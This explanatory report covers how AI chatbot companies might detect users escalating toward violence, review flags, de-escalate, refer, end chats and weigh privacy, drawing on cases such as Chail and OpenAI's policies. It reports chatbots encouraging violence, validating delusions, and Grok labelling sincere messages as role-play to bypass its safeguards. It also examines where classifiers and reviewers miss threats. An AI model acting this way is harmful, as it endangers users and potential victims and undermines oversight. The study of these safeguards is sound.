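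Even an abandoned attack usually becomes known through a later disaster. Gavalas left the airport without hurting anyone. If he had recovered, there would have been no wrongful death suit, and perhaps nobody outside Google would have known why he went there.

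## Detecting escalation across many conversations

Often only the company that runs the chatbot could learn of a planned attack in time, and it would have to find the plan among millions of ordinary conversations. The company can seldom identify a threat from one message, because most people who write "I could kill her" are only angry. Several weeks of messages can show whether an angry user is starting to plan an attack.

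Suppose a man writes in March that he can't stand his former manager. In April he says he pictures pushing her down the stairs. In May he mentions that she leaves work at six by the back door. In June he says a knife has arrived, and a week later he says his sister has taken his dog. Many harmless people could write any one of these sentences, but together they show a fixed target, growing detail, preparation and possibly a farewell.

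Chail's published messages followed a similar course in under three weeks. He first called himself an assassin, then later named the Queen and said that he would die the next day. The sequence is easy to see now because lawyers and the judge picked those messages out of thousands.

### How much a pattern adds

Several signs are better evidence than one, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that one user in a million will attack someone in the coming year, and that each of four signs is ten times as common among future attackers as among everyone else. A user who shows one sign then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. If the signs are independent, showing all four multiplies the odds by 10,000, to about 1 in 100. That may well justify having someone read the conversation, but about 99 out of 100 such users would not attack anyone that year.

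Harmless users often show several warning signs together. A thriller writer needs a victim, a weapon, a timetable and perhaps a last letter, so writing a novel can explain all four. The most useful evidence is detail that fiction would not explain, such as a victim in the story who has the same name and working hours as a manager the user complained about in an earlier conversation.

Changes over time matter too, though they can be hard to interpret. If the man stops mentioning his manager in July, he may have calmed down, or he may have made up his mind and become careful.

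### What a system has to remember

A classifier that reads each message separately can't detect a trend. To detect one, a program would have to pick out the relevant facts from each conversation, such as a target, a weapon or a date, and save them to the user's account. It would compare each new fact with the earlier ones and, if the result passed some threshold, send the dated list to a reviewer. The reviewer would also need the original messages, since a note that the user "bought a knife" could come from a chat about cooking.

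The company therefore has to store an account identifier, the dated notes, and the text they are based on. Companion apps such as Replika, which keeps conversations for two years, may already have most of this. They would still need a program to search the text for signs of danger, which would make storing it more intrusive.

OpenAI uses a limited form of detection across conversations in ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but does not say how long. It says the summaries are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies and does not mention passing them to human reviewers.

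In a 2024 document on its compliance with EU law, OpenAI described an older, simpler system that tracks each account's policy violations and automatically sends warnings. It would probably miss the man in the example for months, since complaining about a manager or rehoming a dog doesn't break any rules.

OpenAI also said in October that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). This might have changed ChatGPT's answers to the Florida State University suspect about guns and the student union, if the system had counted his earlier messages as warning signs.

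How long a system keeps its notes determines which trends it can find. Notes that expired after a month would have covered Chail's whole relationship with Sarai but only the end of the Florida State messages, which ran for more than a year. Keeping notes longer would reveal slower escalation, but it would also preserve angry remarks from people who have long since calmed down.

No retention period helps if the user spreads his messages across several services. Many companion users regularly use more than one chatbot. The man could complain about his manager to a Replika companion and ask ChatGPT about knives, and neither company would see the pattern.

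### How OpenAI reviews a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes automated detection, human review of what the software flags, and deeper investigation of the most worrying cases.

The automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known harmful ones. Blocklists and hash-matching detect only what is already on a list, so detecting a man who describes his manager's routine in his own words depends mostly on the classifiers and reasoning models.

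Trained staff then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They judge whether the user has broken the rules and whether they may carry out violence. Staff then either drop the case or pass it on. OpenAI says this step matters because software can pick up a signal without fully capturing the user's intent. Staff can close the account, and the user can appeal.

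A small number of cases go to investigators, who assess the overall risk using structured criteria, much as hospital assessors do. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The assessment may lead to a referral to police. OpenAI says its criteria allow for users who never discuss a target, a method and a time in the chat. This is sensible because few of the attackers in the Secret Service study who threatened their targets said where or when they would attack.

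The company does not publish the criteria, the number of flags, the number of reviewers, how often they are wrong, or how long a flagged conversation waits for review. About two hours before the Florida State shooting began, the suspect asked how the country would react to a shooting there, so a review the next morning would have been too late.

OpenAI's staff began searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress fairly recently. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries reporting by *The New York Times*, describes an earlier period when the company's investigators looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for those signs.

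Companion apps could copy these stages more easily than they could staff them. Replika's privacy policy already mentions automated detection and human review, but a company as small as Nomi's maker has few people to review conversations.

### A screening example

A hypothetical app has 10 million users, 10 of whom will attack someone in the coming year. Even a classifier that flags 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would produce 9 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 11,000 would be a future attacker.

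Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation. They keep 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, which would be remarkably accurate. About 8 future attackers remain, along with 1,000 people who would not have hurt anyone. The two stages have missed about 2 attackers, and a user flagged at both stages has less than a 1% chance of being a future attacker.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users who are attackers. In the table, only the number of future attackers changes, while the error rates stay the same.

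| Future attackers among 10 million users | True flags after review | False flags after review | Chance that a remaining flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | About 1 in 125 |
| 100 | 81 | 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

For mass attacks in public places, the top row is the most realistic. The Secret Service counted 180 attackers in the United States over five years, or roughly one person in nine million each year. The base rate would be much higher if we counted every murder and serious assault, or screened only users who have already disclosed violent thoughts, although nobody knows how often those users attack someone.

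The example also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. In practice, reviewers read the same words as the classifier, and the harmless users they see are the ones it rated most dangerous. If this overlap led reviewers to uphold 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, they would be left with 10,000 harmless people and the same 8 attackers.

Classifiers also cannot find attackers who never confide in the chatbot. If only half of the 10 future attackers wrote anything revealing, the two stages would find about 4 of the 10, and the number of false flags would stay the same.

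OpenAI appears to filter much more strictly than in the example. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published by *The Observer*. At the example's rates, about 80,000 harmless users a year would still be flagged after human review. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported just over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about 800 a year at that pace. Either the early stages flag far fewer people or the investigators drop nearly all remaining cases. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell which, or how many dangerous users the filtering misses.

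### Too many flags for the reviewers

At 15 minutes each, the example's 100,000 flags would take 25,000 hours to read, or a year of full-time work for about 15 people. At ChatGPT's size, the same rates would require nearly 1,200 people. A company can cut the work by raising the score at which the classifier flags a user, but it will then miss more of the dangerous users.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, whose experience opens the article, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. A reviewer may need to read many of a user's messages to judge one remark.

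Flags help only if someone acts on them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. The allegation concerns self-harm, but a threat against someone else could go unanswered in the same way.

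Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found a similar gap when he studied the case of Allan Brooks, whose long conversation with ChatGPT had become delusional. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The company's support staff also did not recognize how serious the situation was.

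Reports from users may not fill the gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group behind the test of ten chatbots, says in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that the company left nearly all of the group's reports of harmful content unanswered. Staff may have read some of them without replying.

### How accurate real classifiers are

Moore and colleagues published unusually detailed checks of the Gemini model that labelled their chat logs. Three of the researchers judged the same messages and agreed with one another only slightly more (kappa 0.61) than Gemini agreed with their majority judgment (kappa 0.57). The researchers knew the definitions and still often disagreed, so some of the error comes from the messages and definitions themselves, and a better model would not remove it.

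In a small check of how well Gemini detected violent thoughts, raters upheld 8 of the 10 messages it flagged. In the full review, the researchers treated a message as flagged for violence only if Gemini scored it at least 9 out of 10. Even with this high threshold, they upheld only 62% of the messages flagged as violent, compared with 85% of those flagged as suicidal.

The number of violent messages that Gemini missed is unknown. The raters also checked ten random messages for this label and found no misses, but violent messages were so rare that a random sample of ten would almost never contain one. Across all 28 labels, the raters found 25 real instances in the random samples, and Gemini had missed six of them.

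Gemini wrongly flagged 51 of the 391,562 messages for violence, or about one user message in 3,800 if about half the messages came from users. At that rate, a person who writes 20 messages a day could expect about two false flags a year. Ordinary users would probably get fewer than the troubled people in this study, but a company that treated one flagged message as an alarm could still end up investigating many of its most talkative customers.

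The researchers gave Gemini only the message in question and the three before it, so these results can't show how well software tracks a user over weeks. They recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages.

OpenAI has tested tracking over longer periods, using conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. In cases of possible harm to others, OpenAI reports that safe replies improved by 16% within long conversations and, with the GPT-5.5 Instant model, by 52% across several conversations. The company does not give the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether the system could identify a dangerous user for review.

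The safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more to users, since a mistaken note about violent intent could affect replies in later, unrelated conversations.

Other evidence suggests that a good model can use context. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five chatbots with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing, while Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions. The test involved delusion rather than violence, but it shows that long conversations don't have to weaken a model's safeguards.

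None of these results gives the most important number for the screening example, the share of future attackers that a system flags. To estimate it, researchers would have to match chat logs with later attacks, including attacks by users the system never flagged.

### Fiction and euphemism

Role-play is probably the largest source of false flags on companion apps, because many users use them to write stories, some of them violent. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get Gemini to separate role-play from sincere statements. In one borderline case, a chatbot wrote about blowing up "fake worlds for fun" and then about something that would fire only when it was supposed to. Gemini and one human rater counted this as encouraging violence, but the other two raters did not.

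A system can make the opposite mistake by treating a sincere statement as a game. Nicholls found that Grok often classed disturbing messages as role-play without ever checking whether the user was playing, which let it bypass its own safeguards. A companion app could have dismissed Chail's statements in the same way, because he called himself an assassin, had invented a villain modelled on *Star Wars*, and was talking to a fictional girlfriend.

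The way a user sees a story can also change. One participant in Moore's study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A system that had marked the early conversations as fiction would need to update that label when the user started talking about the character as real. It could look for details from his ordinary life appearing in the story, or the chatbot could ask him, out of character, whether any of it is real.

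A classifier that relies on explicit words can miss violent intentions expressed through euphemism. Moore and colleagues warn that people have many euphemisms for suicide, and there are others for violence, such as "dealing with" someone. Their label for violent thoughts covered only explicit statements, so "Friday is the day" would not count, even if the user had explained a week earlier what he meant to do on Friday.

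Chail wrote to Sarai about his "purpose" several days before he explained that it was to assassinate the Queen. A program that processed only the last three messages would have lost that explanation within minutes. A program that stored it could have used it to interpret every later mention of his purpose and to reassess the earlier ones.

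## De-escalating a conversation about violence

De-escalation means using replies and other steps to lower the chance that a person acts violently. Clinicians and police negotiators regularly do this with people who say they want to kill someone, and their methods are the obvious model for how a chatbot should answer such a user. Nearly all the evidence for de-escalation comes from conversations between people, and much of it concerns suicide.

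### What clinicians and negotiators do

If the man who plans to stab his former manager told a psychologist about his plan instead of a chatbot, she would probably respond first to his feelings, perhaps by saying that he sounds humiliated by the way he lost his job. Police negotiators call this active listening. They repeat back what a person has said and name the emotion in it before trying to change his mind, on the theory that people rarely take advice from someone who hasn't listened to them.

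De-escalation is widely taught, but the evidence for it is thin. Negotiators rely mainly on case records and training exercises. A 2018 Cochrane review looked for randomised trials of de-escalation with adults whose aggression did not come from psychosis, and found only one, in French nursing homes for people with dementia. The evidence from psychiatric wards is better. In the Safewards trial, staff on English wards adopted ten measures, including a method of talking patients down. Conflict fell by about 15% compared with the control wards, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to talking patients down.

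The psychologist would also make clear that she does not approve of the stabbing. Moore and colleagues made the same distinction in their chat logs, using one label for replies that treated a user's anger as understandable and turned to safe ways of coping, without endorsing harm. Human raters agreed with Gemini on only three of the ten messages it had given this label, so a company would struggle to use software to check whether its chatbot responds this way.

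The psychologist then asks directly whether he has a knife, whether he knows where the manager will be, and whether he has already gone there. His answers show how close he is to acting and give the psychologist something specific to work on. Reviews of research on suicide have found no sign that asking about it plants the idea, as people often fear, but researchers have studied questions about killing others much less.

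Negotiators also try to delay any violence, because tiredness and second thoughts usually help them. The psychologist might get the man to agree to stay away from the manager's office until they next speak. This advice is based mostly on experience, and it probably works better against sudden rage than against a plan someone has held for months.

She would then try to put some distance between him and the weapon, for example by asking him to leave it with his brother. The best evidence for this also comes from research on suicide, where limiting access to guns and pesticides has reduced deaths. For violence against others, some American studies link laws that take guns from people under domestic violence orders to fewer killings of partners. But those studies didn't test conversations like this one, and a knife is easy to replace.

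The last step is to bring in someone else. Gatekeeper training, a type of suicide prevention course, teaches ordinary people to ask directly about suicide, persuade someone at risk to accept help and connect them with it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) notes that programmes to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to getting help but have not, on average, made them more likely to get it.

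### Trials of automated replies

No published trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot can talk down a potentially violent person. The closest large experiment on aggression dealt with insults. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) identified 26,298 Reddit users who had insulted someone between November 2019 and April 2020. They randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive one of 35 prewritten replies. Some replies thanked users for their opinions but not their language, some told them to stop, and some were jokes.

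The replies did not affect whether users insulted anyone again in the following week (odds ratio 1.013, where 1 means no effect). Only users who had often insulted others posted fewer insults afterward. By the study's estimates, users whose earlier comments were 20% insults posted about 18% fewer insults after a reply, while users who rarely insulted anyone posted slightly more. Among the frequent insulters, the share of comments that were insults did not fall, so some of them may have posted fewer comments overall.

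The abstract is more positive, stating that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults and that appreciation worked best. But there is weak evidence that appreciative replies also came with slightly higher odds of another insult. Hemphill and colleagues found no clear backlash, which is the more useful result. A single canned sentence from a stranger is also a poor stand-in for a reply from a companion chatbot that knows the user's history.

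Chatbots have had some success in changing beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Over three rounds, the chatbot responded to the evidence each person gave for the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The participants were not people planning attacks, and the researchers did not measure whether they became less dangerous.

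Most other work scores chatbots' replies. For *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against online extremism. The foundation has tested 11 chatbots on conversations about grievances. A chatbot failed a conversation if most of the human judges failed it; the foundation did not require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about when venting becomes a risk. In the extremism tests by Dukić and colleagues, Claude was the only chatbot that consistently de-escalated while recognising that a user might be radicalising. Most of the others kept their initial stance.

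That persistence suggests the early replies matter most. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a 2026 study of simulated mental health conversations, supports this idea. It replaced the first worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one, let the same chatbot continue, and compared the result with an unedited version. The study concluded that changing one early message could reduce later harmful patterns. However, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with calming the user, because a language model tends to continue in the manner of its earlier messages.

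### Staying in character, stepping out or refusing

A companion chatbot can object to violence without dropping its persona. If a man with a grudge thinks of the chatbot as his girlfriend, he may care what "she" thinks. But he may also treat her objection as part of the story, and a delusional user could fit it into the delusion. The chatbot would also be using feigned affection to influence someone who may be ill.

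Dropping the persona shows the user that the conversation has become serious and lets the chatbot ask about his real life. But the change can feel like losing a friend at a bad moment, and it doesn't always work. Google says Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas that it was an AI, and he still killed himself. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to keep the companion's name and tone but leave the fictional story and say that it is a program, although nobody seems to have tested this on people with violent thoughts.

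*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users' growing attachment to them, distinguishes an explicit shutdown from "engaged refusal", in which the chatbot keeps talking but rejects the specific thing the user wants. If the man asks how to find out when his manager leaves work, a chatbot using engaged refusal would decline to help and ask what happened between them, which is close to what the psychologist would do. The test's simulated users have to keep pushing after a refusal, perhaps less directly, so a chatbot can't pass by objecting once and then giving way.

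### Helplines built for suicide

Most crisis protocols for chatbots assume that the user is the person in danger. In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI describes de-escalating, giving local crisis numbers and encouraging contact with loved ones when users are in distress or at risk of harming themselves. For users who may harm others, it describes only refusals, bans and referral to the police. A man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts needs the support described for users in distress, but his messages could lead to a refusal, a ban or a police referral instead.

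Even when users disclose suicidal thoughts, models recommend outside help more reliably than they keep recommending it after a refusal. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose models. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down help up to ten times. Every model recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but the models varied widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued through all ten.

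More persistence was not clearly better. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject, while the four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Models that gave up on outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Two percent of the 8,818 replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it, the question gatekeeper training would start with. The researchers tested the models without the instructions that consumer apps add, so a companion app built on one of them could behave differently.

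Someone who might hurt another person has fewer services to contact than someone who is suicidal. In Britain, the Respect Phoneline advises people worried about their own abusive behaviour towards a partner. Life After Hate, an American charity, helps people leave violent far-right groups. Neither service fits a man who wants to stab his former manager. He could call a general crisis line, but if a chatbot offers him a suicide hotline without explaining why, it will seem to have misunderstood him.

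ThroughLine, a New Zealand firm that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired, connects users with a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. It covers set categories such as self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), ThroughLine was testing a tool for people drawn to violent extremism that would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. As of April 2026, the tool had no release date.

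OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) offers a precedent for addressing potential offenders. It announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, sees a weakness in existing online programmes, which make first contact with people who are radicalising but often fail to keep them talking. A chatbot could keep someone talking at any hour, but a similar approach to violence would still need services with people able to take referrals.

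### Alerting someone the user trusts

ChatGPT has offered a feature called Trusted Contact since May 2026. An adult user names someone in advance, and OpenAI alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk. OpenAI built the feature mainly to address the risk of suicide and self-harm. It only helps users who have set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that it was hard to find. When a new user asked about it, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

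Psychologists who spoke to NPR saw some value in it. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said people in her peer support groups had wanted a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could help people overcome their reluctance to involve others.

The trusted-contact feature has an extra problem when a user discloses violent intentions, because the contact may be the target. A man might name his girlfriend as his contact and want to kill her months later. An alert could warn her in time, but it could also lead her to confront him alone. The system would need to check whether the contact appears in the threats, and it might still miss her if he used a nickname. A sibling or friend outside the quarrel is a safer choice. Chail's twin sister, whom he tried to send his journal to, might have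 been a good choice.

Alerts can also fail to arrive. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of those conversations produced an alert. The tests did not cover threats against other people, but a family that relied on such alerts could be wrong to assume that no alert means no problem.

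### Ending the chat

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to automatically end a chat that shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new safeguards were due to start rolling out within weeks. The safeguards also include less detail about past mass attacks for users of any age and tighter limits on weapons information for teenagers.

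OpenAI says it is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on ways to intervene earlier, but it has not defined the warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny. The word "fixating", for example, could describe a man who returns every night to his plan to stab someone, a father with intrusive thoughts about his baby, or a woman who keeps talking about the ex-husband who beat her. Parents already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on similar alerts for pauses.

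The case for ending such chats is strongest when the chatbot is doing harm. Chatbots tend to keep whatever stance they have adopted, so one that has started praising a plan will probably continue, and it is better to end the chat than to let it. Ending the chat also denies the user practical help and shows him that what he said is unacceptable. It may give him time to cool down, unless he continues the conversation on another app.

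The drawback of ending the conversation is that the user may have no one else to talk to. Elliot Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, told Reuters that if a chatbot shuts down the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support. Taylor has a business interest in referrals, but his point is sound. The Reuters report also cites a New York University study which found that extremists' sympathisers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened moderation. A user whose grievance began with rejection might also see a closed chat as another rejection.

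*DeEscalWild* (2026), a benchmark for training police, is the closest professional measure, and it suggests that ending a chat achieves little by itself. It scores an officer's conversation from 0 to 100 by how it ends. If the officer disengages and the person is no calmer, the result counts as "containment" and scores 26 to 50, because the problem will probably return. To score higher, the officer has to reduce the person's anger and remove the immediate risk of harm. Losing access to a chatbot does not necessarily stop an attack either, since OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later carried out a deadly school shooting in Canada.

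Dukić and colleagues want companies to do more than refuse, disengage and block, including helping users who are not yet an imminent danger. With most users who talk about violence, it would be better for the chatbot to end the role-play or refuse the subject but keep the conversation open. Ending the chat makes sense when someone keeps asking for practical help with an attack, or when the model can't stop agreeing with the user. In either case, the closing message should offer a way to reach a person, and someone at the company should read the conversation.

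### A better reply to Chail

When Chail wrote on 5 December 2021 that he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him, the chatbot could not have determined whether he was serious. It could have written a short reply that suited either case.

| Reply on 5 December | Why |
|---|---|
| "I'm glad you told me, and I still want to talk to you." | He seems to fear rejection. This answers the fear without admiring the assassin. |
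| "Is this part of a story, or are you thinking about killing a real person?" | A direct question costs a player very little and makes it harder for a sincere user to hide behind the game. |
| "If it's real, I'm against it, but I'd like to know what has happened." | It states the objection before he gives any details, and invites him to explain the grievance. |

By 17 December he had said he would probably die, and now he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. There was no longer any need for the chatbot to ask whether he had a target, though it was still unclear whether he was serious.

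| Reply on 17 December | Why |
|---|---|
| "I don't think that's wise, and I don't want you to kill her." | It reverses the reply he actually got and mentions the victim. |
| "It sounds as if this has come to matter more than anything else, and I'd like to understand why." | It acknowledges how strongly he feels without accepting that he has a mission. |
| "You said a few days ago that you'd probably die doing this. Are you thinking about suicide?" | It uses the app's memory to connect two warnings, and asks plainly. |
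| "Do you have a weapon, and have you chosen a day?" | The answer would help a human reviewer judge the danger. |
| "If you have one, please ask someone in your family to lock it away tonight." | It puts distance between him and the weapon, and means that another person learns of it. |
| "I'm a computer program. I can't keep either of you safe, and I can't promise to keep this secret." | He had sworn Sarai to secrecy. The chatbot should not promise what the company may have to break, or pretend that it can protect anyone. |
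| "I want you to live, and I want her to live." | It gives him a simple reason to stop that he might remember later. |

The second reply is too long for one message. The chatbot should send the first two sentences, wait for an answer and spread the rest over the next few exchanges so that it doesn't sound like a questionnaire. It offers no phone number at first because a suicide line wouldn't make sense until he had said whether he was suicidal. If he said he was leaving for the castle, the chatbot should skip the questions, tell him not to go and urge him to call emergency services.

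The reply keeps Sarai's friendly tone but drops the pretence that she is a person. It doesn't argue with Chail about angels, and it leaves out the promise the real Sarai made on Christmas Eve, that they would be united in death. Even with this reply, Chail might have lied about the crossbow, deleted the app or created a more agreeable companion.

Chail remembered being told that his purpose was to live, which hints, but does not prove, that a short, personal sentence can stay with someone. Because the words he remembered were about his own life, the reply's last sentence mentions his life first and then the Queen's.

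## Privacy and the cost of being watched

Warning a user that a chatbot can't keep his secret is honest, but it may make him stop talking. That risk is the main argument for leaving such conversations alone. Evidence can test whether warnings have this effect, though most of the evidence comes from therapy and schools.

### What users may mean by privacy

People use the word "privacy" for at least three things. One is secrecy, meaning that no other person learns what the user wrote. A man who has told his companion chatbot that he wants to stab his former manager loses secrecy if his sister reads his phone or a reviewer opens the conversation. Another is freedom from automated scanning, which he loses when software searches his messages for signs of danger, even if nobody sees the result. A third is control over what the company passes on, and to whom. Michael Harvey, the privacy commissioner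 of British Columbia, stressed control in Harvey (2026), *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, where he spoke of "control over an essential part of who we are".

A safeguard can affect one aspect of privacy without affecting the others. OpenAI's safety summaries involve scanning but, as far as the company has said, no human reader. A contractor who reads a chat ends its secrecy even if nothing leaves the company. A referral to police takes away the user's control as well. Someone can therefore object to referrals and still accept scanning that only improves the chatbot's replies.

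Users have less privacy than many assume. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that all the main providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warned users of this in the interface. OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A Washington Post review, carried by the Daily Herald, found a dozen instances in two years of chats appearing in court, many of them obtained from searches of users' own devices.

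| Where he says it | Who learns of it | What they can do | Does he know the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Nobody, unless someone finds it | Nothing | Yes |
| Friend | The friend | Argue, comfort him, or tell anyone | Roughly, if he knows the friend well |
| Therapist | The therapist | Treat him, or break confidence if he is dangerous | Usually, because many therapists explain the limits |
| Companion chat | Software, and perhaps a reviewer | Reply, close the account or call the police | Often not |

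In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist finds it hard to see a difference between a chatbot prompt and a search query, text message or email, and argues that all of them deserve the same protection from monitoring. But an email provider doesn't write the replies. When a company's chatbot tells a man that his plan to kill someone is wise, the company has more responsibility for that conversation than an email provider has for the emails it delivers.

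The comparison with therapy has limits too. American law generally protects what a patient tells a therapist from being used in court, but it does not protect chatbot conversations in this way, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) explains. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for similar protection. Such protection would not rule out referrals, since therapists in most American states may or must break confidentiality when a patient is dangerous. Unlike a chatbot company, a therapist has also met the patient and can see him again.

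### The argument against monitoring

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts because they feel unobserved.
2. If they know that the company is watching, many of them will stop.
3. Once they stop, nobody has a chance to dissuade them.
4. Meanwhile, false reports hurt people who would never have attacked anyone.

If all four are true, monitoring could do more harm than good, even judged only by the number of people hurt.

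Some evidence suggests that people confide in chatbots because they feel unobserved. Many companion users in the Elon survey trusted that their chats were private, and Chail swore Sarai to secrecy. But nobody seems to have asked users whether they would have said the same things knowing that staff might read them. Chatbots are also patient and available at any hour, which may matter as much. Futurism reported that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats to police. A year later the company was still referring users to police, so some people continue to disclose, perhaps because they haven't heard about the policy or don't care.

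The evidence that monitoring silences people comes mainly from surveys of therapists. After a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists must protect people their patients threaten, one legal writer predicted the "end of effective psychotherapy". *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), a doctoral thesis, collects the surveys that followed. In 1978, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In 1993, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information.

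These surveys recorded therapists' impressions of their patients, and the questions differed, so the two figures don't show a trend. Edwards also points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the new duty exposed them to lawsuits. Internet use provides better evidence that people change their behaviour when they feel watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The same may not hold for companion chatbots, because looking something up is different from confiding in a companion.

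Monitoring probably silences some people more than others. A man who is planning an attack has an obvious reason to be careful. So does a father who keeps imagining that he will stab his baby, although he may be harmless and badly need to hear that such thoughts are common. A lonely user with no violent plans might not change what he writes.

A user's silence removes a chance to dissuade him only if the chatbot would have discouraged violence. He may be better off not confiding in a chatbot that encourages it, as ChatGPT sometimes did in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

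Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users confide plans for attacks that they will otherwise carry out, and the chatbot dissuades 10 of them. The company then announces monitoring, and 40 stop confiding. Its system flags half of the other 60, and the police stop half of those 30. The chatbot dissuades four or five of the remaining 45, so about 20 attacks are prevented in total, nearly twice as many as without monitoring. With the other numbers unchanged, monitoring would prevent fewer attacks only if the chatbot could dissuade more than about 27% of the users who confide in it. This calculation leaves out the harmless users who lose a place to talk or get a visit from the police, and there would be far more than 100 of them.

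### Duty-to-warn laws and the homicide rate

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards tested whether a known risk of exposure leads to more killings. American states adopted their versions of the California rule at different times. Some required therapists to warn of a serious threat, some only allowed them to, and a few had no rule. Edwards compared homicide rates before and after each change and found that mandatory laws raised them by 5%.

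The thesis version covers 1981 to 2003 and gives the method in detail. In simplified form, the main equation is:

log(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × discretionary duty + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The two duty terms equal 1 when a state has that kind of law and 0 when it doesn't, so α is roughly the proportional change in homicides associated with a mandatory law. The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes nationwide changes from year to year. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend and controlled for unemployment, police spending, cocaine and many other factors.

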